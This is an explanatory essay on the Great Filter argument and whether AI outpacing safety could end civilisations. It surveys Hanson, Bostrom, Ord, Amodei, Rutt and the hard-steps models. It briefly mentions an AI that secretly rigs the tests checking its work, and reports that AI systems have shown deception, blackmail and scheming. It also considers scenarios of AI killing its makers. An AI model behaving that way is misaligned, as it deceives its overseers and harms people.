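# AI as a Great Filter: whether capability growth outrunning safety could end civilisation

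## The silent sky and the Great Filter argument

The Great Filter is whatever stops nearly all dead matter in the universe from becoming a civilisation that spreads lastingly and visibly through space. The economist Robin Hanson named the idea and gave it its standard form in *The Great Filter* (1998), after writing a first version in 1996. He observed that nobody has seen any sign of a civilisation beyond Earth, and argued that some sign ought to be visible by now. If he is right on both counts, some step between chemistry and star-faring must be extraordinarily unlikely, and it matters a good deal to us whether that step is in our past or our future. More recently, writers have applied the argument to AI. Some, including the astronomer Michael Garrett, think AI may end civilisations before they spread. Others use "Great Filter" more loosely, for the danger that AI systems become more capable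 faster than people learn to make them safe.

### Fermi's question and its sharper versions

The question of why we see no sign of extraterrestrials is older than the term "Great Filter". In the summer of 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi walked to lunch at Los Alamos with Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. On the way, they talked about flying saucers and a New Yorker cartoon that blamed aliens for the disappearance of the city's rubbish bins. At lunch, after the conversation had moved on, Fermi asked where everybody was. The others laughed because they understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials.

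By the 1980s the story was turning into legend, so Eric Jones published letters from the three surviving guests in *Where Is Everybody?* (1985). York, who remembered the most, recalled that Fermi quickly estimated the chance of an earthlike planet, of life on it, and of humans given life, as well as how long high technology lasts. Fermi concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. He then suggested that interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that technological civilisations might not last long enough to achieve it, though York warned that his memory of these last remarks was hazy.

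The phrase "Fermi paradox" did not appear in print until 1977, and *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (Gray, 2016) argues for retiring it. Gray thinks Fermi doubted that interstellar travel was possible, but not that extraterrestrials exist. This probably oversimplifies Fermi's view, because Gray's quotation from York leaves out the preceding sentence, which is about the visits that ought to have happened. But Gray is right that the strong form of the argument came later, from someone else.

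In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, the astrophysicist Michael Hart (1975) began from what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from outer space live on Earth now. He then tried to show that distance and time cannot explain it. A ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light would reach Sirius in 88 years. If it ran on nuclear fusion, it would have to set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel, which Hart thought modest. If a civilisation settled the hundred nearest stars and its colonies then did the same, the frontier would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or roughly double that if each colony paused before sending out its own ships. The Galaxy is about ten billion years old, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the first star-faring species had arisen so recently that its ships were still on their way.

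People who accept this arithmetic usually explain Fact A by how aliens behave. They suggest that aliens may prefer contemplation to travel, or may blow themselves up soon after they discover atomic energy. Hart replied that such a theory might hold for one species in one period, but it explains Fact A only if it holds for every species at every stage of its history. Even if the inhabitants of a planet of Vega had no interest in space in 600,000 BC, their descendants a thousand years later might have had some, and so might a species living near Procyon. By the same test, Hart accepted that one or two civilisations may well have died in nuclear wars, but he thought it unlikely that all of ten thousand had.

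In a 1980 paper that Gray quotes, the physicist Frank Tipler then proposed replacing living settlers with machines of roughly human intelligence that build copies of themselves. He estimated that, with the rockets of the day, such machines could explore or colonise the Galaxy in less than 300 million years. Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, pointed out that machines avoid both the fragility of living passengers and the expense of keeping them alive. Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler in 1981 when he cut off money for NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, still argued that if extraterrestrials existed, they would be here.

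The astronomer and novelist David Brin (1983) supplied the broader term in *The Great Silence*. It refers to the absence of any observed sign of extraterrestrial civilisations, whether a visit to Earth, a radio signal, or waste heat from an enormous structure around a distant star. Ćirković (2016) emphasises this broader absence in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, a reply to Gray. He argues that the puzzle doesn't depend on what Fermi meant at lunch, and that it has become worse. He cites calculations by Charles Lineweaver that put the median age of Earth-like planets in the Milky Way at 6.4 billion years, almost two billion years older than Earth. If life elsewhere has developed at roughly the same pace as life here, most civilisations have had an immense head start on ours.

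Gray had already objected, in the paper that Ćirković was answering, that nobody has searched properly for signals. Radio surveys of much of the sky had covered 0.3 gigahertz of a usable window at least nine gigahertz wide, and had typically spent only minutes on each position. This is a fair objection to any inference from missing radio signals, but it is much weaker against Hanson's argument, which rests on the absence of alien settlers and engineering.

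A formula helps to show what remained for Hanson to add. The Drake equation estimates N, the number of technological civilisations now in the Galaxy, as a product:

N = R × P × n(e) × f(l) × f(i) × f(c) × L

R is the rate at which suitable stars form, P is the fraction of them with planets, and n(e) is the number of planets per star that have liquid water and the other ingredients of life. The next three factors are the fractions of such planets on which life appears, then intelligence, then technology. L is the average lifespan of a technological species. Brin wrote in *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, that he had catalogued more than a hundred explanations of the silence, which generally work by shrinking a factor in an expanded version of this equation. People who think humanity is alone shrink the factors on the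 left, while SETI enthusiasts, who want life to be common, have to shrink those on the right, such as L. Brin found it ironic that these supposed optimists needed so much death and failure to explain the silence.

### Hanson's argument, step by step

Hanson expects life to keep spreading because on Earth it has filled every niche it could reach. A few individuals can fill a new niche even if most of their species has no wish to. When imperial China turned away from exploration, for example, Europeans explored instead. So even if most of our descendants are content to stay at home, some will probably leave, provided that society stays competitive enough for a minority to act on its views. Even people absorbed in virtual reality would want more matter and energy for their computers, and spreading out would help them survive a local disaster.

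Hanson thought slow interstellar ships were already nearly feasible for a society rich enough to build them, and he expected self-reproducing machine intelligences weighing less than a kilogram within a few centuries. He put the chance that our descendants reach an "explosion" within a million years at better than one in a thousand. He used the term for an expansion at close to the speed of light that uses nearly all the matter and energy it can economically reach. Once an explosion has grown too large for a single disaster to destroy, only another explosion should be able to stop it.

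Hanson's one data point, as he calls it, is that nothing of the kind has arrived. Colonists on that scale ought to leave marks. They might surround stars with solar collectors, enclose them completely in Dyson spheres, or take them apart. Yet Jupiter is intact, the asteroid belt looks natural, and astronomers can explain the behaviour of stars and galaxies very well without assuming that anyone intervenes. Hanson concludes that no civilisation in our past light cone (the part of space and time from which light could have reached us) has ever become the source of a lasting expansion. The conclusion stops about a million years before the present, to allow colonists time to make their presence obvious.

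Between ordinary matter and such an expansion he lists nine items, and says that the list is incomplete:

1. The right star system, with organic compounds
2. Something that reproduces, such as the molecule RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multicellular life
7. Animals with big brains that use tools
8. The stage humanity has reached
9. A colonisation explosion

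Specialists in different fields have a plausible story for each step. Biologists can sketch how molecules began to copy themselves and how cells became complex. Technological optimists can project economic growth continuing until it reaches the planets and then the stars. If all these stories were right, we would see a universe full of activity, but we don't. So at least one story is wrong, and the step it describes is far harder than it looks. The Great Filter is the combined improbability of all the steps.

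How improbable? In an appendix Hanson writes down the number of expansions that should have reached us by now:

∫ 4π t² F(T − t) dt, taken from t = 0 to t = T

Here T is the age of the universe less a million years. The integral adds up shells of space at increasing distances, and therefore at earlier times. F is the chance, per unit of volume, that an expansion had started in a given shell early enough for news of it to have reached us. The total cannot be much more than one, or we would very probably see the result. Since the visible universe holds about 10²² stars, the chance that any one star gives rise to a lasting expansion cannot be much above one in 10²².

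Hanson warns that a few unlikely steps cannot explain the silent sky unless they are unlikely enough. Even if life arose only once per galaxy, we would still have to explain why no expansion has reached us from any of the perhaps hundred billion other galaxies.

### Early filter and late filter

Everything up to item 8 is behind us, and the move from 8 to 9 is still to come. The part of the Great Filter that lies before humanity's present stage is the early filter, and the part still ahead is the late filter. The data point constrains only their product:

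(chance of getting as far as us) × (chance of going on to expand) ≲ 10⁻²²

If one star in 10²⁰ produces a civilisation like ours, such a civilisation has at most about one chance in a hundred of expanding. If one star in a billion does, that limit drops to one in ten trillion. If fewer than one star in 10²² produces one, the silence puts no limit on our future. The easier the steps behind us were, the worse our prospects are, and Hanson sees hope for the future as directly opposed to the belief that life and intelligence evolve easily.

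This leads to his oddest conclusion, that finding life elsewhere would be bad news. The question was topical when he wrote, because in 1996 a team under David McKay had reported possible traces of ancient life in a meteorite from Mars. If Martian cells had evolved independently of ours, the first few steps on the list must be fairly easy, and the improbability must lie in later ones. Hanson allowed that we would learn very little from such a discovery if Earth and Mars had shared some rare condition, or if life had travelled from one planet to the other. A radio signal from another civilisation would be worse news than microbes, since it would make every step up to radio look easier, and a nearby source would be worse than a distant one. Hanson wanted the searches to continue largely because they might find nothing, whereas SETI researchers usually justify their work by what extraterrestrials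 might teach us.

Finding a fossil on Mars would remove one reason to think that humanity has already passed the Great Filter, but it would not make the future any more dangerous.

### Where Hanson looked for the filter

Hanson expected to find most of the filter in the evolution of life and intelligence. Some biologists, including George Gaylord Simpson and Ernst Mayr, had long complained that astronomers put the odds of intelligence far too high. Hanson used a statistical model of how very unlikely steps would be spaced in the fossil record to estimate that there were roughly nine on the way to humans. He added one step for the right kind of star and planet, and one for whether humanity survives or soon destroys itself. Eleven steps with an average chance of one in a hundred each give a combined chance of one in 10²², enough to account for the whole filter.

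That tally gives humanity about a one per cent chance of getting through the rest of the filter. Hanson offered it as one way of making the sum work, and he stressed that the improbability need not be evenly spread. On this tally, twenty of the filter's twenty-two factors of ten would be behind us and we would still be 99 per cent likely to fail, so having most of the filter in the past is much less reassuring than it sounds.

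His reason for favouring biology is also weaker than the rest of the essay. He picked the biological steps because he thought we understood them least, yet his conclusion warns against this habit of placing the improbable step wherever nobody has looked. He partly defends his choice by trying to identify the particular steps and their timing, but it remains a judgement, and he leaves ample room for disagreement. Physics might also supply part of the answer if, for example, interstellar travel were impossible or the universe were much smaller than it looks, though he found that less plausible.

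Hanson was much more critical of explanations from social behaviour. Carl Sagan and William Newman had argued that civilisations either destroy themselves or lose interest in territory and aggression. Michael Papagiannis had imagined a galaxy of stable, spiritual societies that had given up material growth. This seemed to Hanson like wishful thinking. If nine civilisations in ten turned inward, that would supply only one of the twenty-two factors of ten. The change could account for a large share of the filter only if almost every civilisation in a situation like ours went through it, and nobody had given a reason to expect that. It would also be unlikely to last, because wherever variation survives, the groups that reproduce and spread come to outnumber those that do not. To stay put permanently, a society would need worldwide control over births, economic growth and even the movement of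 ideas.

Catastrophes are a slightly stronger candidate in Hanson's essay. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that nuclear war or ecological collapse destroys all but one in a million civilisations at our stage. That would still leave sixteen of the twenty-two factors of ten unexplained. War would also have to come before a civilisation has spread across its solar system, unless its weapons can destroy a sun, and ecological collapse would have to come before people can end their dependence on biology, for instance through machine intelligence. Hanson treats machine intelligence as a means of travel and survival and does not include it among his disasters.

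### Bostrom's two conditions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, brought the argument to a wider public and tightened its reasoning about the future. He describes the filter as a probability barrier that starts with billions upon billions of places where life might arise and ends with no civilisation that we can see. His colonists are Tipler's machines, which he calls von Neumann probes, after the mathematician who worked out the theory of self-copying constructors. Probes from a single civilisation would reach every planet in the Galaxy within a couple of million years at a tenth of the speed of light, or within about twenty million years at a hundredth.

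Bostrom gives two signs that a past step may have been a severe filter. It should have happened only once, and it should have taken a very long time after everything it needed was in place. Flight and sight don't qualify, because each evolved several times. The step from simple cells to complex ones fits both signs, since as far as anyone knows it happened once, after about 1.8 billion years. The appearance of intelligence on Earth is no evidence that it appears easily, because everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it arose, however rare intelligent life is.

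As for the future, most of the disasters that people worry about are poor candidates. Asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes would miss some civilisations by luck, and the lucky ones could go on to fill the Galaxy. The fall of an empire costs a few centuries or a few thousand years, which is nothing to a species with a head start of hundreds of millions. Bostrom thinks the likeliest late filter is a technology that satisfies two conditions:

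- virtually every sufficiently advanced civilisation eventually discovers it
- its discovery leads almost universally to existential disaster

These are far more demanding than the usual question about a dangerous technology, which is whether it might destroy us. An invention that gave humanity an even chance of survival would be extremely alarming, but if every civilisation faced the same odds, it would only halve the number expected to survive, which does little to explain the silence. Bostrom likewise argues that a substantial probability of destroying humanity is not enough to make something a plausible Great Filter.

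His list of possible catastrophes includes superintelligent AI with destructive goals, alongside nanotechnology weapons and high-energy physics experiments. He does not ask whether AI in particular meets the two conditions.

### Some terms

Capability means what an AI system can do, measured by the tasks it completes. Alignment is how closely the system pursues what its developers and users intend. A system can be capable but badly aligned, such as a program that writes excellent software but secretly rigs the tests meant to check its work. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

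An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. It need not kill anyone, since Bostrom counts a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody could ever overthrow. The fall of Rome does not qualify, because people recovered. The usual definition refers to humanity, but Bostrom's refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life". If an AI wiped out humanity and went on to flourish in space, that might not count as an existential catastrophe under his definition, though it clearly would under the usual one.

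## Two claims about AI that share the name

Someone who calls AI "the Great Filter" may mean that AI explains why we see no sign of alien civilisations, or that it could end our own in the next few decades. Evidence for one claim is mostly not evidence for the other, though writers often conflate them.

The cosmic claim is that AI stops almost every civilisation from expanding through space, and that this explains the Great Silence. The local claim is that AI capability could outrun safety and destroy or permanently cripple our own civilisation, whatever happens elsewhere. Safety here includes alignment, the means of checking and containing AI systems, and the institutions that govern them.

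### Why neither claim implies the other

The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, cited an estimate by the philosopher John Leslie that humanity runs at least a 30 per cent risk of extinction. Leslie's figure is not specific to AI, but if AI alone carried a risk that high, the danger to us would be enormous. Suppose that a million civilisations had reached our stage, near enough and early enough for us to see what became of them, and that each ran the same risk. About 700,000 would have survived. A 30 per cent risk therefore accounts for about 0.15 factors of ten, out of the twenty-two that Hanson wants to explain.

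If N civilisations have reached our stage and a share s of them gets past AI, we should expect to see about N × s expansions, provided that nothing else stops them. The cosmic claim holds only if N is large and N × s is no more than about one. With a million civilisations, for example, AI would have to stop about 999,999 of them. If ours is the only civilisation that got this far, there were no others for AI to stop. The local claim doesn't depend on N.

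Even if we knew that AI would destroy us, the cosmic claim wouldn't follow. Our companies and governments might be handling the technology unusually badly, or the AI that destroyed us might go on to settle the Galaxy itself.

The inference from AI being the Great Filter to AI ending our civilisation is a little stronger than the reverse. If AI stops 999,999 of every million civilisations from spreading into space, and we have no reason to think ourselves special, it will probably stop us too. But a civilisation can stay on its home planet without being destroyed. AI might make life there so pleasant that nobody bothers to leave, or it might faithfully serve a government that forbids leaving. Neither outcome requires a misaligned AI, and the pleasant one need not harm anybody. The existence of a Great Filter alone implies even less about AI, because the filter might lie almost entirely in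 the origin of life.

A radio signal from another civilisation would bear on the two claims differently. In Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, people who receive a message from a more advanced civilisation take heart, because its senders have evidently not destroyed themselves. Hanson (2021), in *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*, thinks such a signal would be bad news. I think both reactions are reasonable, because the first is about survival and Hanson's is about whether a civilisation becomes "big and visible on astronomical scales". A civilisation that had communicated by radio for ten million years without becoming big would be encouraging evidence about survival but discouraging evidence about expansion.

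### Five hard cases

An outcome is part of the Great Filter if it stops a civilisation from expanding in a lasting and visible way, but it explains much of the apparent absence of alien civilisations only if it happens to nearly every civilisation. An outcome is an existential catastrophe if humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Outcomes often meet one definition but not the other.

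| Outcome | Part of the filter? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war that a few civilisations survive | Yes, for those that never recover | Yes, for those that never recover |
| An AI that kills its makers and then colonises | No | Yes |
| An AI that kills its makers and stops working | Yes | Yes |
| A stable world government that bans expansion for good | Yes | Yes if it is a tyranny; disputable if life is good |
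| A comfortable civilisation that never leaves home | Yes | Not on the usual definition |

Suppose one civilisation in a hundred rebuilds after its nuclear war. The other ninety-nine have each suffered an existential catastrophe, yet war accounts for only two of the twenty-two factors of ten. For the one that rebuilds, the war was neither a filter nor an existential catastrophe, however many people died. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) makes the same distinction in *The Precipice*, counting an unrecoverable collapse as existential but not a new dark age.

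An AI that kills its makers and then colonises space would not explain the silence. Hanson counts machine intelligences among the colonists, so this AI passes the filter even though its makers don't. An AI that stops working after killing its makers could explain the silence. It might depend on power stations and chip factories that only its makers knew how to run, or it might finish its task and have nothing further to do. A cosmic claim based on hostile AI therefore requires that nearly all civilisations lose control of their AI and that nearly all of those AIs then fail to spread.

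The ban on expansion is a filter for Hanson, who lists "permanently banning colonization" beside self-destruction in the last step of his tally. Whether it is also a catastrophe depends on how people live under it and what we think they have lost. Ord counts a dystopia with no way back as an existential catastrophe, but a mild and popular ban is harder to judge. Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years, while some stars in the Galaxy will last for trillions. The loss is therefore drastic for anyone who counts the Galaxy as part of humanity's potential, but not necessarily for someone who mainly wants people to live well.

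Whether the comfortable civilisation has suffered an existential catastrophe depends on how the term is defined. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) asks, among other things, whether such a catastrophe is a loss of potential or of expected value. A civilisation that could leave home at any time has lost no potential. But if it never will, its future may have much less expected value than it would otherwise have had, at least for someone who thinks more flourishing lives would be better. On the definition used here, it has suffered no catastrophe. It is still part of the filter if every faction stays home forever, though Hanson would doubt that this could happen without something like the government's ban.

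### Four gaps that writers run together

Writers often frame both claims as a race between something fast and something slow, but they choose different pairs. In Garrett's version, AI arrives before a civilisation has independent settlements in space that could survive a disaster at home. Others describe technology outpacing law, power outpacing wisdom, or AI capability outpacing alignment. A remedy for one of these gaps may not help with another. Faster rockets, for example, would help a civilisation settle space sooner but would not make AI systems easier to align.

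Law lags behind technology because companies change their products in months, while legislatures usually take years. Passing more laws sooner doesn't necessarily close the gap, because a rule can be badly designed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, admits in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that even his company's voluntary safety rules have drawn lines that looked important beforehand and silly afterwards. A law might also require testing AI systems for hidden goals before anyone knows how to do so reliably.

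Alignment is a technical problem, whereas wisdom concerns the people who use the technology. If researchers solved alignment, so that every system did exactly what its owner intended, the gap between capability and alignment would close. The gap between power and wisdom might still widen, because a dictator would have fully obedient systems. Amodei compares obedient AI to a country of mercenaries for this reason. Conversely, a wise and well-governed society could still build a misaligned system by mistake.

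In the local claim, the capability-safety gap is the amount by which the safety achieved falls short of what a given level of capability requires. Safety here covers alignment, containment and the institutions that govern AI. Capability growing faster than safety isn't enough to create a gap. It could grow ten times as fast and do no great harm while the systems remained easy to contain. Even slow growth could eventually reach a level at which one mistake is fatal.

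### Technological adolescence, from Sagan to Rutt

Sagan did much to popularise the idea that humanity is passing through a dangerous adolescence. According to Dreier (2022), he and his partner, Ann Druyan, first wrote *Contact* as a film outline in the early 1980s. The novel came out in 1985 and the film in 1997, shortly after his death. In the film, a panel asks an astronomer what one question she would put to the aliens, and she says she would ask how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves.

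In his commentary for the tenth anniversary of his television series *Cosmos*, reproduced in the blog post *Our Technological Adolescence*, Sagan counted some 50,000 nuclear weapons in the world and wondered whether people would learn to use their tools with wisdom and foresight in time. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) imagined many worlds where life evolves, intelligence appears, and science gives its discoverers the power to save or take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations limit what they may do and survive the "time of perils", while others perish.

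Sagan's story about the cosmos is a warning about technology in general. It can't explain why we haven't detected other civilisations, because he says that some survive and doesn't suggest that they are extremely rare. The adolescence metaphor also assumes that civilisations can be expected to mature. Parents expect this of teenagers because they have seen other teenagers grow up, but nobody has observed another civilisation.

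Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, quoted Sagan's many-worlds passage in *Wired* magazine and turned from bombs to genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Self-replication alarmed him most, because one robot can become many, while a bomb goes off only once. The new technologies would not need rare materials or large plants, so individuals might soon do damage that once only a state could do. Private companies were also developing them for profit, so nobody had much reason to publicise the dangers. Joy thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030.

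His claim is local, and it is broader than the claim about AI. One of the people he cites, the roboticist Hans Moravec, even describes a future that counts against the cosmic version. Moravec expected robot industries to compete for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. Those industries would end humanity, but their expansion would probably leave signs visible from other stars.

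Bostrom added a condition missing from Sagan's story, that a technology can explain why we detect no alien civilisations only if it ruins nearly every civilisation that discovers it. In his 2008 essay, he makes neither claim about AI and only lists it among possible catastrophes.

Ord opens his first chapter with Sagan's many-worlds passage. He argues that humanity's power has grown until it can destroy itself, while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". Mammal species typically last about a million years, he notes, and if that were an eighty-year life, our species, at 200,000 years, would be sixteen. He puts the existential risk from all causes at about one in a hundred for the twentieth century and one in six for the twenty-first. If it stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving four centuries.

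This is again a local claim, with AI as one danger among several. Ord wants people to learn to align machines before the machines become more powerful than humans. He thinks humanity will probably survive, and he knows of no fundamental obstacle to reaching other stars, so he is not claiming that almost every civilisation fails.

He is less clear about what he means by wisdom. He writes of maturity, coordination and foresight. After quoting Sagan's complaint that we have become powerful without becoming "commensurately wise", he cites a speech by Barack Obama in support of the same idea. Obama had called for progress in human institutions and for a moral revolution. These may well help each other, but a country can reform its institutions without its people becoming wiser. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the argument from wisdom.

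Amodei begins his essay, published on 26 January 2026, with the scene from the film of *Contact*, and wishes he had the aliens' answer. He writes that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it is unclear whether its social, political and technological systems are mature enough to wield it. He is much more specific than Sagan or Ord, defining "powerful AI" as systems that are smarter than Nobel prize winners in most fields and can work alone for weeks, with millions of copies running at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought such systems might be only one or two years away.

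He asks the reader to picture a country of 50 million such geniuses. The country might have hostile aims. Terrorists might use it to kill people, or a government or company might use it to seize power. Even if it were peaceful, it could disrupt the economy, or change the world so fast that nobody foresaw the effects. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

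Amodei rejects the argument that disaster from hostile AI is inevitable. According to that argument, training on many tasks will teach a system that power helps with all of them, so it will come to seek power everywhere. He thinks this treats a vague story about incentives as a proof. Real models pick up a mix of humanlike motives from the text they learn from, and don't single-mindedly pursue one goal. But AI systems have already shown deception, blackmail and scheming. As systems become more capable and coherent, he expects some of their odd behaviour to be destructive, and he thinks this is reason to worry even if we don't know exactly how it will happen.

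Amodei makes the local claim, giving no figure for the risk and saying that our odds are good if we act decisively and carefully. Near the end he imagines thousands of worlds, each meeting its hardest test when it learns to "shape sand into machines that think". But if the odds were good on thousands of worlds, many would survive, and we would still have to explain why we can't see any of them. He also thinks that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is untenable because rivals would carry on. He would rather deny advanced chips to autocracies and use the few years gained to build AI more carefully. Amodei runs a company that sells this technology, which is a reason to scrutinise his claim that nobody can stop it.

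Jim Rutt, a former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, comes closer to joining the two claims in his 2026 essay *The Silent Sky and the Test Ahead*. He considers four possibilities: we are alone, others exist within reach, others exist but remain hidden, or others arose and died. If others died, he suspects it was because they failed at governance. Competition pushes even decent people towards recklessness, because each laboratory or state expects its rivals to race ahead if it holds back. The same failure might therefore kill one civilisation through an engineered plague and another through a machine that consumes its creators.

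Rutt's cosmic claim is about governance, with AI as one of several ways to fail, and he offers it only as a possibility. He says the silence doesn't prove that civilisations destroy themselves. He is wrong, though, that the Great Filter argument needs only "most" civilisations to fail. If nine in ten of a million civilisations failed, a hundred thousand would survive. His machine that consumes its creators also has Moravec's problem, unless it stops consuming everything else too.

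He is more careful about remedies. He wants the builders of any technology that could end civilisation to make a public safety case before they deploy it. The case should show, among other things, that they can contain a failure and that somebody has the authority to stop the system. He also warns against a world government so controlling that it becomes "a global prison", which he considers an existential catastrophe itself.

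Rutt anticipates the reply that humanity has avoided nuclear war for eighty years and may be learning. He answers that eighty years of one civilisation is too small a sample to show much about the next eight thousand. That is fair, but the same sample can't show that governance nearly always fails either. He adds that dangerous capabilities are growing faster than institutions can respond, but he doesn't measure the speed of either.

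He concludes that all four possibilities are reasons to treat such technologies with far more care. If so, his advice doesn't depend on why we haven't detected other civilisations. The explanation could still affect how much we stand to lose, since the end of humanity would be a greater loss if there were no other minds anywhere. But it wouldn't change how likely AI is to cause that loss.

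## Whether there is a filter to explain, and where it might lie

The lack of any sign of alien civilisations is puzzling only if we had good reason to expect them. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that we never did. They think the expectation comes from multiplying best guesses as though they were measurements. If they are right, the lack of signs should not surprise us, and we don't need AI to explain it.

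### Multiplying guesses

Most people who use the Drake equation choose a single number for each factor and multiply them. To show what goes wrong, Sandberg and colleagues imagine a galaxy of 100 billion stars, where the chance that a star produces a civilisation is the product of nine factors. Each factor is known only to lie between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely.

If each of the nine factors is set at its best guess of 0.1, the chance per star is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. The galaxy would then have a hundred civilisations on average, and the chance of finding none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But some of the factors may be much lower than 0.1, and a few low values make the product far smaller. When the researchers repeatedly drew all nine at random, 21.45 per cent of the simulated galaxies were empty. The average was still a hundred civilisations, because some galaxies had very many.

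Astronomers know the rate of star formation to within a factor of about ten, but nobody knows how much of a young planet has the right chemistry for life, or how often that chemistry produces any. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that this uncertainty spans 200 orders of magnitude or more. They model the number of origins of life per habitable planet as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a generous central value of one and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy is then 27 million, but the median is 0.32.

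| Basis of the estimate | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published guesses, recombined at random | 30% | 10% |
| The researchers' own ranges, ignoring the silence | 52% | 38% |
| The same, after finding nobody around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| The same, if nobody has ever settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The silence also changes what we should believe about each factor. If a product turns out lower than expected, the factor we know least about is the most likely reason. Sandberg and colleagues find that the median for the origin of life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on which observation they use, while the median lifespan of a civilisation falls by a factor of about two at most. They conclude that the improbable step is probably behind us, and that the silence is very weak evidence that we will soon die out. Something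 still has to be improbable, so there is still a Great Filter, but our existing uncertainty about biology already allows for it.

An obvious reply is that the result depends almost entirely on the curve for the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues largely agree. With every other factor at its most optimistic value, that curve alone still gives a 41 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy. If life instead starts on at least one habitable planet in a hundred, even the lowest values in their other ranges give one civilisation for every ten million galaxies, so we could not be alone in the observable universe.

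Another problem with their method is that adding uncertainty nearly always makes an empty universe more likely, because a probability can't exceed one but can be arbitrarily close to zero. Even the discovery of a new chemical route to life could have this effect if a modeller responded by widening the range of probabilities in both directions. The discovery should instead raise the bottom of the range, because life would have one more way to begin.

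The highest figures in the table are also questionable, because the formula behind them counts every detectable civilisation as one that settles the Galaxy, which leaves out the late filter. If we allow for a late filter, the silence should also lower our estimate of the chance of getting through it, by an amount that depends on how uncertain we are about that chance. Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion could change if the uncertainty about past steps shrank below seven orders of magnitude, or if the share of civilisations that become detectable were radically uncertain. Anyone who argues that technology accounts for most of the filter therefore has to take seriously survival odds as low as one in 10¹⁵.

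### Five locks and an hour

The fossil record might show which steps were improbable. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten billion years of steady burning. Evolution has no obvious connection to the burning of stars, so it would be a coincidence if intelligence usually took about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If it usually took much less time, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter preferred a third possibility, that intelligence usually takes far longer than a star lasts, so the few planets that produce it have been lucky. His paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) calls a step hard if it is "against the odds within the allowed time".

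Hanson explains what such luck looks like with an example about picking locks. You have an hour to open five locks, one after another, by trial and error. They have from one to five dials, with ten numbers on each. You will nearly always fail, since success comes about once in ten thousand attempts, but on the rare occasions when you succeed the times look like this:

| Lock | Usual average time (hours) | Average time when all five open (hours) |
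|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Two dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Three dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| Four dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| Five dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left at the end | – | 0.24 |

The last lock is ten times harder than the one before it, yet in a successful hour it takes no longer. A lock that usually needs 100 hours has a tiny chance of opening in any given minute, and that chance is practically the same at the start of the hour as at the end. Its difficulty therefore affects whether it opens in time, but hardly affects when. With n hard locks, the opening moments fall like n random points on a line and cut the available time T into n + 1 stretches of equal average length. The chance of opening all of them is approximately

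Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

where each a is the usual time for one lock. Once we know that they all opened, the a's drop out.

Hanson found major changes in the fossil record roughly 0.3 billion years apart, which implied seven to nine hard steps and about 0.3 billion years of habitability left for Earth. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses a newer estimate of 1.1 billion years left, which implies about four steps. The gap of about 0.4 billion years before life appeared implies twelve or thirteen. The paper takes six as a cautious middle value, but the wide range shows that two intervals from one planet can't narrow the number much.

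The model also can't measure the size of the early filter. A step that usually takes thirty billion years and one that usually takes thirty trillion would leave the same spacing between steps in the geological record. For the same reason, life's early start on Earth is only modest evidence that life starts easily.

### Were the steps hard at all?

*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) suggests that there may have been no hard steps. The researchers examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, and the gaps between them are fairly even, as the lock example predicts. The researchers think both patterns could have other causes.

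A step may look unique because its other instances died out. Plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists widely treated this as a one-off. Then they recognised that an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, had acquired its own photosynthetic structures from a different bacterium some 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known. If they had died out in the distant past, palaeontologists would almost certainly have missed this second origin.

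The first success may also have prevented others. Once cyanobacteria had filled the oceans, a rival with half-formed machinery for making oxygen would have had little chance. The oxygen they produced also destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had begun. This weakens one of Bostrom's two signs of a severe past filter, which is that the step happened only once.

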